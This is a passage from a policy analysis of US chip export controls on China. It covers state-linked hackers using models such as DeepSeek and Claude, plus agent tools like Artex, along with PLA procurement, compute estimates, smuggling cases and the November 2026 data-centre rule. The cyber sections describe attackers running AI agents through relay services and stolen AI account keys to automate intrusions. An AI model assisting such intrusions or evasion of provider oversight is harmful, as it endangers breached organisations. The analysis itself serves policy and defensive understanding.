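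The attribution also needs some care. TechRadar reports that one early sign pointing to China was the use of Artex. That is weak evidence, because anyone could download the tool. Microsoft lists two North Korean groups among Artex's users, and iAfrica reports that South Korean police arrested seven people who had used it in most of their attacks on more than 90 organisations. Officials have since become more confident and may have better, unpublished evidence. Nobody has publicly identified the model behind these breaches.

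China denies these accusations. After the December report, a spokesperson for its embassy in Washington said China "consistently opposes and cracks down on hacking activities in accordance with the law". The spokesperson also accused others of using cybersecurity to smear China, The Straits Times reported. The embassy had said much the same about ConnectWise in October. These general denials don't address the servers, transcripts or malware that the companies describe, so they carry little weight against the better-documented cases, though somewhat more against the agencies' claims, for which the evidence is still mostly secret.

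### What the record leaves out

The public evidence depends heavily on who can observe the hackers' activity. OpenAI and Anthropic report on hackers who used ChatGPT or Claude, but private use of an open-weight model leaves no record for a provider to report. Artex makes the problem worse because one attack can switch between several providers. Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026) relays Microsoft's warning that no single company can see all the activity in its own records.

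Chinese hackers seem to have moved from American models in 2024 and 2025 to Chinese ones in 2026. This may partly reflect who was reporting. Early accounts came from the companies that ran the models, while many later ones came from investigators who had gained access to the attackers' servers. Some groups could have been using DeepSeek all along. But DeepSeek's models also became much better at hacking in that time, so some of the change is probably real.

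Investigators also learn most from careless hackers. Hunt.io found its evidence on servers that still held the operators' logs. Artex leaves its own name in files and account names, and its bursts of rapid attempts stand out in a victim's records. According to iTnews, Rohit Nambiar, who worked on a Google report about Artex, said the activity in the report was the work of unskilled attackers who wanted to see what would happen. He also said Google had no evidence of hacking without any human control.

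A careful group that used a private model to look for unknown flaws, and then broke in by hand, might leave no sign of AI. The Chinese company 360 Security Technology is among several that claim to have built models that find flaws as well as Anthropic's Mythos does. In Infosecurity Magazine, Colin Ferris of the security company Silverfort warns against confusing what investigators saw in one operation with assumptions about what the Chinese state can do. The known cases may understate China's best abilities, but the lack of evidence doesn't prove that it has better ones.

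The companies that publish these reports also benefit from them, since CrowdStrike and Microsoft sell protection against such attacks and Anthropic campaigns for tighter chip controls. But Microsoft and CrowdStrike reached similar conclusions about Artex from separate campaigns, and the FBI, in its own analysis, agrees with CrowdStrike about DeepSeek. This makes the Artex evidence considerably stronger than Anthropic's account of November 2025, which nobody outside the company has been able to confirm.

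### Whose chips the hackers used

| Case | Model | Main use | Link to the Chinese state | Where the model ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charcoal and Salmon Typhoon, reported February 2024 | OpenAI's models | Research, translation and help with code | Firm (Microsoft) | OpenAI's service |
| About 30 targets, reported November 2025 | Claude | Most steps of an intrusion | High confidence, but Anthropic alone | Anthropic's service |
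| Hong Kong servers, June 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, with Claude Code | Reworking attacks and making fake pages | Disputed: "Chinese actors" in SC Media, state-sponsored in Deepwatch | Not known |
| Groups followed by TeamT5, reported August 2026 | Often DeepSeek | Routine tasks and malware | State-affiliated (TeamT5) | Not known |
| Earth Krahang, reported October 2026 | Not named | Building a scanning tool | Known Chinese group (TrendAI) | Not known |
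| Suspected Earth Lamia, reported October 2026 | Probably Claude, through Claude Code | Moving through a breached network | Low confidence (TrendAI) | Reached through relay services |
| Organisations in Taiwan, 2026 | Not known | Several agents planning attacks | Suspected | Not known |
| Storm-0940 and ConnectWise, October 2026 | Not named | Scanning and gaining access, with Artex | Firm (Microsoft) | Not known |
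| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | Mainly DeepSeek | Intrusions at many targets, with Artex | Firm (CrowdStrike) | Not known, perhaps its own computers |
| Schools and universities, reported November 2026 | Not named | Control of a breached network | None established (Kaspersky) | Perhaps the attackers' server |
| Theft of AI account keys, October to November 2026 | Commercial models | Finding more keys, with Artex | Moderate confidence in "China-nexus" groups (Amazon) | Providers' services, on stolen accounts |
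| Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon, reported November 2026 | Not named | Not specified, with Artex | Firm (Microsoft) | Not known |
| CIA, FBI and Agriculture Department, reported November and December 2026 | Not named | Several quick intrusions, with Artex | "Most likely" (US officials) | Not known |

No one has shown that the hackers in these cases used chips that the controls are meant to keep out of China. Where the model's location is known, it ran on the developer's service, and the hackers needed only an account. Some didn't pay for one. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), Amazon's decoy systems recorded a campaign in which Artex agents searched for the keys to other people's AI accounts, then used the stolen keys to run more searches, with the computing billed to the victims.

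Two news reports weakly suggest that hackers ran models on their own hardware, but neither identifies a chip. Help Net Security writes that the model in Kaspersky's case ran on the attackers' control server, which could mean either the model itself or only the program that sent requests to it. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Vapor Panda may have cut its costs by running models on its own computers.

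Vapor Panda's token count does allow an estimate of how many chips its campaign needed. In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, 14 times what AISI allows for a whole attempt on one of its ranges. Suppose the group used DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 13 billion active parameters:

2 × (1.3 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^9) ≈ 3.6 × 10^19 operations

At 10 per cent utilisation, one H100 would finish in about 100 hours. If each of 200 targets had required as much, the campaign would have taken 20,000 chip-hours, or about 77 chips running for 11 days. V4 Pro, the larger model, would have needed about 290 chips. Caching could cut either number of chips by nine-tenths. The count excludes the text that the agents wrote and everything the worker agents read, which would raise the total. But CrowdStrike singled out that intrusion, so most of the others probably took less computation.

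Even several times 290 chips would be a small number for a state or a cloud company. Buying the same work from DeepSeek would also have been cheap, since 1.4 billion tokens would cost about $17 by AISI's estimate of the cost of running V4 Pro. At that price, a group would have more reason to run its own model for secrecy than to save money. Limiting China's chip supply would hardly have affected this campaign, unless the shortage had been so severe that DeepSeek couldn't serve customers at all.

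The controls could have affected it earlier, when DeepSeek trained the model. If leading Chinese developers trained on restricted Nvidia chips, as their published weights suggest, some of the models that hackers now use may be as good as they are because of hardware that the controls were supposed to withhold. This is the most plausible link between chips and the attacks in the table. The link is weakest for V4 Flash, the model that Artex users prefer, because training it would take only about five weeks on 2,048 H100s. If DeepSeek had been a year behind, the hackers could also have tried Claude through a relay, as the suspected member of Earth Lamia did.

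Tom Kellerman of TrendAI thinks China's advantage "lies less in the AI itself" than in how its hacking groups coordinate their work and share tools and stolen access. The Greek intrusion fits his view, since the agent depended on files that people had stolen years before. Hackers with those advantages can do a lot with a cheap model. Chip controls have a better chance of limiting thousands of long intrusions run at once, or a search for unknown flaws in huge amounts of software. But a state would probably do such work on its own computers, where outside investigators are least likely to see it.

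## Other military uses of language models in China

When BIS introduced the chip controls in 2022, its military concerns included planning, intelligence, electronic warfare, autonomous systems and weapons design, but not hacking. The PLA has since experimented with language models in all five areas. If the models make computing power more useful in those areas, they strengthen the case for the controls even if the cyber argument fails. But some of this work needs a data centre, some has to run on a drone, and some hardly involves language models.

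### What a tender shows

Most of the public evidence comes from tenders, in which a PLA unit describes what it wants and invites companies to bid. A tender is good evidence of what officers want, but the winning company may deliver something useless or nothing at all. Papers and patents are usually weaker evidence, because a researcher can propose a system that nobody has agreed to pay for.

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related tenders from 2023 and 2024. They found no requests for major weapons systems. Most of the tenders they reviewed had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, so they think many were for trials. They defined AI broadly, including robots and virtual reality, and their sample ends just before DeepSeek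 released R1. The tenders are no longer online and CSET doesn't cite them individually, so outsiders can't easily check its reading of them.

PLA units later began asking for DeepSeek by name. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025, found dozens of such notices from the previous six months, on a platform that carries about 25,000 notices a day. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes an October 2024 tender for a military office network that would run models from Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai. It also mentions a tender for a cyber range in which DeepSeek would support "intelligent attack". The congressional investigators who reported this tender didn't identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

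### Planning and decision support

A language model can help a staff officer planning an operation to read reports, compare options and write orders, though older optimisation programs are better at jobs such as scheduling aircraft. Probasco and colleagues found requests for systems that would forecast unrest from news and social media, allocate resources and help commanders respond to major events. They think the PLA has a special reason to want such help, because it distrusts its own officers' decisions. In January 2026, according to IANS, the PLA sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.

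*An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, by chinatechnosphere, describes Tianji, a commercial model that the Chinese company DataExa launched in 2023 to plan missions, allocate forces and compile intelligence. Its largest version has at least 130 billion parameters and apparently runs on six Huawei chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each. That is plausible, since 130 billion parameters stored in 16 bits each take up 260 gigabytes and the six chips hold 384. A headquarters could run this model without a data centre or American chips.

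War games could take much more computing power. If planners had DeepSeek V4 Pro play out a battle 10,000 times, using 10 million tokens each time, it would take about 10^22 operations, assuming 2 operations per active parameter per token. At 10 per cent utilisation, 1,000 H100s would need a little over a day. A large company or a military laboratory could run this, but not every headquarters could do so daily.

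Some PLA researchers doubt the models' judgement. The Jamestown Foundation cites experts at an army academy who warned that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes produced unstable or high-risk plans, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Defence institutes that evaluated models found that response times varied and that the tests were too small to support firm conclusions. Giving a headquarters more chips would do little to improve a model's judgement, but using a better model might. The compute that matters most for military planning is therefore probably what civilian developers use to train models.

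### Intelligence analysis and propaganda

Language models probably add most to intelligence work, because so much of it is reading. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, cites an August 2025 tender for a DeepSeek system that would translate several languages, extract key information, draft documents and analyse flight paths. Earlier tenders in the CSET sample covered translation from Ukrainian, live translation of foreign broadcasts and automatic weekly reports.

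*Artificial Eyes*, a June 2025 study by the American security company Recorded Future, used patents, procurement records and academic papers to examine how the PLA might use generative AI in intelligence. These sources show what people in the PLA and the defence industry are probably exploring, but Recorded Future warns that the sources don't necessarily represent official policy.

Reading text takes surprisingly few chips. For a billion tokens a day, equal to 7,000 or 8,000 novels, V4 Pro would need:

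2 × (4.9 × 10^10) × 10^9 ≈ 10^20 operations

At 10 per cent utilisation, about 11 H100s could keep up. But an intelligence service that intercepts phone calls and video on a national scale might want to process hundreds of times as much, which would take thousands of chips. Of the uses BIS named in 2022, this is the one for which language models have most clearly made extra computing power worth having. A state would also be unlikely to advertise this work in a public tender.

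Propaganda is an obvious use for language models, though it wasn't one of BIS's main concerns in 2022. McFaul and Bresnick describe a tender for a DeepSeek model to use with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems. According to Dawn, the US intelligence agencies thought the PLA probably planned to use language models to create fake news and imitate people online. This would take very little computing power. By the same method of estimation, one H100 could write a million posts of 200 tokens each in a little over two days.

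### Electronic warfare

Electronic warfare means finding, identifying and jamming an enemy's radio and radar signals. A radar can change frequency in a tiny fraction of a second, much too fast for a language model to respond, so the equipment relies on small, specialised programs that run on the ship or aircraft itself. Most of the electronic warfare tenders that Probasco and colleagues describe are for programs of this kind, such as algorithms to detect ultra-shortwave signals, interfere with satellites or resist jamming.

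A language model could still explain the results to a commander. Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology argue in a conference paper that DeepSeek could combine data from radar, satellites and drones into a picture of the signals in an area and suggest countermeasures. The paper is not evidence that any unit has such a system.

In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling, according to McFaul and Bresnick. It planned to use versions of DeepSeek and Qwen with 70 billion and 32 billion parameters. The larger model needs 140 gigabytes in 16-bit form and just fits on two H100s, so 16 would leave plenty of room to adapt it to the laboratory's own data. Training a comparable model from scratch would take far more chips.

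### Drones and vehicles

In February 2025, the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. The Taipei Times (2025) reports that it was "powered by DeepSeek", in an article based on a Reuters review of hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records. That could mean that the model steers the vehicle or only that it interprets spoken orders. The P60 exists, but its unveiling is not evidence that the PLA has put it into service.

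Autonomous vehicles mostly need to recognise and avoid objects, which is a task for computer vision. Bresnick says several such applications don't require advanced chips. FDD disagrees in part, listing target recognition and autonomy among the military abilities that chip controls slow down. Training a vision system or practising drone tactics in simulation can use a lot of computing power, but the finished program has to run on hardware the drone can carry.

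Chinese military researchers favour DeepSeek partly because they think it can run on small machines. One paper cited by the Jamestown Foundation claims that DeepSeek uses about 40 per cent less energy in training than systems like GPT-4, but a saving in training doesn't make the finished model easier to run on a small machine. Another paper puts DeepSeek at one-eighth the size of GPT-4, which can only be an estimate because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size.

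The army academy's experts recommended V3 for small platforms because they considered R1 too big. But DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, and both have 671 billion parameters. Storing those at 8 bits each would take nine H100s, so no small drone could carry the full version of either model. Perhaps the experts had smaller versions in mind, or were referring to the long reasoning R1 writes out before it answers.

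A more practical arrangement is to keep the language model at a base and have it direct the drones. McFaul and Bresnick found a tender for a DeepSeek system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. An enemy could jam the connection, so each vehicle would still need a small program of its own to keep operating. Language models might make such a group easier to command, but they add little to the computing power needed on board.

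### Weapons design

Engineers who design missiles and warheads simulate airflow, heat and explosions. They divide the object into millions of small cells and repeatedly calculate how each one affects its neighbours. Rounding errors can build up, so many of these programs use 64-bit numbers. An H100 performs only about 67 trillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers, roughly a fifteenth of its speed on 16-bit ones. A chip that is excellent for language models may therefore perform much less well in these simulations.

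Public records show military-linked institutions using AI chips for simulation. The Straits Times' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* relays a Reuters review of 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026. In April, an institute at Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on missiles and military aircraft, rented at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow. Twenty-four A100s can perform about 470 trillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers, less than half a per cent of the 100 petaflops that BIS set as its threshold for a supercomputer in 2022.

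McFaul and Bresnick cite a July 2025 tender for a server with Nvidia H20s to simulate a "demonstration and verification system", which they think could be useful for modelling weapons. The H20 performs only about 1 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so the buyer probably wanted the server for AI or less exact simulations.

Language models can also help weapons engineers by writing simulation code or searching through research. In May 2025, a senior designer at the Shenyang institute that worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters said that his team was using DeepSeek, according to the Jamestown Foundation. This is one of the few accounts of actual use. If agents learn to set up simulations by themselves, engineers could test many more designs and would then want more computing power for both the agents and the simulations. For now, language models have done little to change the case for keeping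 chips from weapons laboratories.

### Why civilian and military chips are hard to separate

McFaul and Bresnick argue that it wouldn't work for the United States to restrict the PLA's own laboratories and data centres but leave Chinese companies alone. Their reason is that, as far as they know, companies, not the government, develop China's most capable models, and the PLA then adopts them.

The PLA also buys from a wide range of suppliers. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* studied 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024, which went to 1,560 organisations. Of the 338 that won at least two, nearly three-quarters were newer suppliers that declared no state ownership. But state-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing ties to the PLA still led, and 11 of the 15 biggest winners belonged to the traditional defence sector.

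WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes how American chips reach the Chinese military. WireScreen analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which over 540 named a particular chip. The A100 appeared in 177 and the H100 in 58. Military buyers used shell companies or ordered servers containing Nvidia chips from approved Chinese brands. The word "acquiring" in the title is too strong for some of these records, which don't show that the PLA obtained the chips. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes the same 540 records as chips that the PLA "sought". Some requests also predate the October 2022 controls.

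Renting makes it even harder to separate military from civilian use of chips. The PLA's logistics force agreed to buy 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) of chip time from Paratera, a commercial computing company. The Straits Times reports that another Chinese supplier offered H800s at 10 yuan an hour. At that price the contract would buy 2 million chip-hours, nearly as many as the final training run for Kimi K2 used. The chips could stay in a civilian data centre, so customs officers would have nothing to intercept, and they might do military work and serve shoppers on the same day.

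Contacts between the PLA and AI developers are harder to interpret. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint investigation of Chinese models. They reported that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had repeatedly visited Zhipu's headquarters, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but did not say what the visitors discussed. The PLA doesn't need a secret channel to get Zhipu's open-weight models, though it might want help adapting them. It can also use foreign open-weight models. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC's Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes* describes Chinese military interest in adapting Llama, from the American company Meta.

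### How few chips the PLA may need

Jensen Huang has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips and that China doesn't need them to build its military. Hundreds of tenders suggest that the PLA does want them. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) reports that a congressional commission on China reached the same conclusion, and FDD (2025) notes that the Pentagon described the Chinese military as still reliant on American AI chips. But wanting the chips doesn't mean the PLA needs them. Shanxi 100 Trust, which won one of the biggest PLA contracts for DeepSeek tools, builds its systems mainly on Huawei's processors.

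Most of the requests that state a quantity are also small.

| Buyer | Date | Computing power | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLA unit | July 2024 | 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, with V100 or A100 chips available | Not specified | McFaul and Bresnick |
| PLA laboratory | May 2025 | 16 H100s | Electromagnetic and infrared modelling | McFaul and Bresnick |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, cybersecurity school | January 2026 | Two seven-month rentals of servers with 8 H200s each | Adapting AI models and reinforcement learning | The Straits Times |
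| Northwestern Polytechnical, another institute | April 2026 | At least 24 rented A100s | Structural and fluid simulation | The Straits Times |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, management school | October 2026 | 2 H200s | Not specified | The Straits Times |
| NUDT | 2019 to 2025 | A cluster of 474 nodes, for 396 million yuan | Not specified | WireScreen |

Even on a generous guess, the PLA would need relatively few chips. If it gave each of 100 headquarters its own copy of Kimi K3, running on the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends, it would need 6,400. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. The headquarters would need about 0.3 per cent of the country's total. No plausible chip control would leave China with too little computing power for that, and the government could give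 the PLA priority.

The small orders may be misleading, since public tenders leave out classified work. McFaul and Bresnick say they can't assess the scale of the PLA's use of American chips. Some military purchases may be large, such as NUDT's cluster, which would have about 3,800 AI chips if each node held eight, a common design. That would be enough to train a large model in a few months if the chips were as fast as H100s. Mass interception could require thousands more. WireScreen found that the controls had caused failed tenders and supplier shortages, so even modest military orders have become harder to fill.

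Still, the PLA's own purchases are a weak reason to restrict a whole country's chips. A stronger reason is that a shortage might delay the civilian models the PLA relies on. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the congressional commission, Luong (2026) finds that China's open approach lets its developers work close to the frontier despite severe limits on compute. If so, the PLA can expect to have a fairly good model even if it can't get the best one.

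A better model would help the PLA only if officers trusted it and had the data and equipment to act on its advice. Andrew Lohn makes a similar point about the United States in a September 2026 CSET report, arguing that winning the AI race does not by itself guarantee a military benefit. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little chance to find out whether a model's battle plans are any good, whereas an espionage group can try a new model on a real target the same day and see whether it gets in.

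## Whether the controls limit China's computing power

The controls can delay Chinese models only if they leave China with fewer chips than it would otherwise have. Chinese organisations get computing power from five sources:

- chips that American rules allow companies to sell to China
- chips bought before the rules covered them
- smuggled chips
- chips rented in other countries
- chips that Chinese companies design themselves

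### China's compute by source

An October 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, put China's total compute at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Analysts usually convert a chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its top speed on 8-bit numbers by an H100's, so an H200 counts as one and most Chinese chips count for less. IFP attributed 24 per cent of China's compute to remote access and 22 per cent to smuggling, Mint reports. That makes about 1.1 million H100-equivalents rented and 1 million smuggled, leaving 2.5 million from the other three sources.

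In November, the newsletter ChinaTalk separately estimated in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* that remote access provides about a fifth of China's compute. The share rises to a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, if only compute suitable for training the most advanced models counts, because rented chips are in much larger clusters than most Chinese ones. If nearly all rented chips are in such clusters, China's total compute would be about 6 million H100-equivalents. The two estimates therefore roughly agree on how much compute China rents, but not on how much it has in total.

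Older figures show how rough these counts are. In April, two ChinaTalk writers separately arrived at about 2.8 million, one by counting chips and the other by adding up the work that Chinese companies do with them. But ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* claimed only that the number was right to within an order of magnitude, and the second writer said his method involved more guesswork. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60 per cent to China's compute, in which case rented chips would make up more than a third of the total.

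| Estimate | Total, in H100-equivalents | Rented | Smuggled | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | About 2 million, apparently without rented chips | – | 660,000 | About 1.2 million |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2.8 million | More than a third | Not separated here | Not separated here |
| IFP, October 2026 | 4.6 million | 1.1 million | 1 million | 2.5 million |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 6 million (implied) | 1.2 million | Not separated here | Not separated here |

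"Everything else" is hard to divide further. In 2024, China legally received about a million Nvidia chips, while Huawei made about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The legal chips were weaker versions that met the American limits, so a million of them equalled far fewer than a million H100s. Chinese companies have also stockpiled chips. DeepSeek gathered a large number from Nvidia before the most recent bans, so it could keep training inside China, according to Jacobs in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*.

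By IFP's figures, nearly half of China's compute comes from smuggling and renting, the two ways around the limits on shipments. But the controls have an effect. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China made. Some of that gap would exist without the controls, since American companies have more money to spend.

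Prices are better evidence that the controls matter. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips that costs about $600,000 elsewhere recently sold for $2.8 million in China, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Buyers wouldn't pay nearly five times the normal price if chips were plentiful.

The high price hurts developers much more than hackers. Suppose the rack holds eight chips, as its normal price suggests. A developer that wanted 10,000 chips would pay $3.5 billion instead of $750 million. A state hacking group could spend $2.8 million on a single rack with enough memory to hold all of Kimi K3's parameters.

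### What the H200 licences produced

In 2026, Beijing did more than Washington to keep H200s out of China. In January, the week BIS announced its new licensing policy, Chinese officials told some technology companies that the government would approve purchases only in special cases, such as for university laboratories, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). The officials didn't define "special cases", which left them free to relax the policy later.

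BIS had approved sales of almost 880,000 H200-class chips by 11 May. That month, Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that Nvidia hadn't delivered any. Buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, which reportedly also feared hidden vulnerabilities in the chips. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

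Beijing relaxed its position slightly in August. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, though the United States had cleared Chinese companies to buy up to 100,000 each, according to Goel's *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*. Regulators wanted companies to keep most of the rest outside the mainland and allowed them to use H200s in Hong Kong, but the city has little spare power or data-centre space.

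Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that the $2.4 billion of licensed sales Nvidia reported for the quarter ending in October included other chips of the same generation as the H200. Even if the sales had all been H200s at $30,000 each, they would have amounted to 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number BIS had approved. Nvidia stopped these shipments in November.

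Full sales would have mattered, though perhaps less than some critics feared. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) calculated in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* that 890,000 H200s would raise China's processing power by more than 250 per cent over its projected 2026 baseline. The same chips would add only about 19 per cent to IFP's total of 4.6 million. IAPS must have used a much smaller baseline, perhaps one that excluded rented and smuggled chips.

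Beijing was able to refuse H200s partly because Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad. Now that the United States has restricted renting, Beijing may reconsider. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* suggests that China could ease the shortage by letting in some of the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. All 600,000 would equal about 13 per cent of IFP's total.

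### Smuggling and the Megaspeed investigation

American prosecutors allege in an indictment that a company bought at least $510 million worth of servers with Nvidia chips and smuggled them to China. When an American export-control officer visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia in December 2025 to check that the servers were there, the company allegedly showed the officer dummy servers fitted with stickers peeled from the real ones. The case is continuing, Mint reports.

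The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed allegedly smuggled some of the chips into China. The Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation, according to ChinaTalk, which puts the company's reported purchases at $7.5 billion or more. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, which perhaps included orders as well as deliveries. In November, Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia after revelations about his relationship with the woman behind Megaspeed, whom the US government has investigated as a possible Chinese spy. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*.

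Megaspeed's purchases don't show how many chips it smuggled, if any. It planned to rent a large amount of data-centre capacity in Malaysia, and until November a company could often legally let Chinese customers use such chips.

Trade statistics offer another way to detect smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap of about $3 billion consistent with smuggling, though the two countries might also classify some goods differently.

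C4ADS, an American non-profit that studies illicit trade, identified three common routes for restricted chips to reach China. Universities and research institutes include Nvidia chips in large contracts with local suppliers, traders send chips through countries such as Vietnam and Malaysia, and shell companies hide the real buyer. In trade records for 2022 to 2025, C4ADS found only $13.4 million worth of chips sent through other countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. It counted only records that name a chip, so the total excludes shipments by smugglers careful enough to leave the name out.

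Estimates of the total therefore depend on what analysts assume about undetected smuggling. Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch AI's full range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and its median is the 660,000 that Feith cited. The higher the true number, the less computing power the controls have denied China.

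Enforcement was weak for most of this period. In 2025, the United States had eight export-control officers abroad, with only one for all of Southeast Asia. Mint reports that there should be 20 by the end of 2026 and could be 65 a year later if Congress pays for them.

### Whether DeepSeek and Moonshot used forbidden chips

In an analysis cited by ChinaTalk, Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, reports that six leading models from four Chinese developers contain numerical patterns that point to Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. If he is right, the developers used these chips, but the patterns can't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law.

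The White House alleged that Moonshot had used Blackwell chips through a facility in Thailand. The allegation describes renting rather than smuggling. According to Tom's Hardware, Moonshot later discussed renting clusters of at least 8,000 Blackwell chips in Europe to serve its customers.

The claim about DeepSeek is more serious but rests on weaker public evidence. The Decoder relays a report that the company smuggled Nvidia chips "on a massive scale". Jacobs describes a stockpile bought before the bans, which could innocently explain some of DeepSeek's chips but not any Blackwells, because those were never legal to import.

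### How the November 2026 rule works

The rule controls the chips in a data centre rather than the service the data centre sells. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere outside the United States that provides, or will provide, a Chinese company with more than 12 million TPP of computing power, equivalent to about 758 H200s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,824).

The rule counts the capacity of several data centres together if they share work or computing resources. It also covers chips already installed. If a data centre starts using them to serve a large Chinese customer, its owner or operator needs permission, according to The National Law Review.

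A supplier can't avoid the rule by not asking who a data centre's customers are. If the data centre refuses to say, the government presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers middlemen, including firms that train models on a Chinese company's behalf.

BIS also requires companies to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk of smuggling. The requirement applies whoever the customer is, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and the shipments are reported monthly.

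Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. BIS guidance of 1 December gives the deadline as 17 February 2027 (Lin, *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*). It is not yet clear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing*, 2026). BIS will decide each application separately and hasn't said what it will consider.

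The rule exempts compute used only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos or products that an app shows its users. The analyst Chris McGuire warned that a broad reading of this exemption would create a very large loophole. DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres for Chinese customers in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform. According to ChinaTalk, this is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance also trains language models, which can use the same chips as recommender systems.

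### What the threshold allows

A Chinese company can still rent up to 758 H200s at one site without anyone needing a licence under the data-centre rule. The table shows how long that many chips would take to do several tasks, under the same rough assumptions as the earlier estimates of training and attacks.

| Task | Time on 758 H200s |
|---|---|
| A campaign like Vapor Panda's, with DeepSeek V4 Flash | About a day |
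| The same campaign with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 days |
| A million practice attempts at short security tasks | 4 days |
| A million practice attempts at long intrusions | 6 weeks |
| Final training run for DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14 weeks |
| Final training run for Kimi K2 | 16 weeks |
| Final training run for DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 year |
| Final training run for Kimi K3 | 2 years |

The threshold is low enough to obstruct the training of a leading model, especially once the developer's experiments are included, but far too high to obstruct most attacks. A hacking group could rent enough chips to run 11 copies of Kimi K3, at 64 chips each, and stay below it.

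A group that wanted more could also rent just under the limit at several unconnected data centres. This would work for hacking, because each agent can do its job separately, but poorly for training, in which thousands of chips must constantly exchange results. BIS said it wanted to stop the training of advanced models, and the threshold is sensible for that purpose.

### How much compute the rule could remove

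Before the rule, IFP expected China's compute to reach 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, of which 2.8 million would be rented. If the rule stopped all the renting and nothing replaced it, China would have 6 million, a third less than IFP forecast but still 30 per cent more than it has now. If training becomes four times cheaper each year, as Amodei estimates, this shortfall would delay a given model by about three months.

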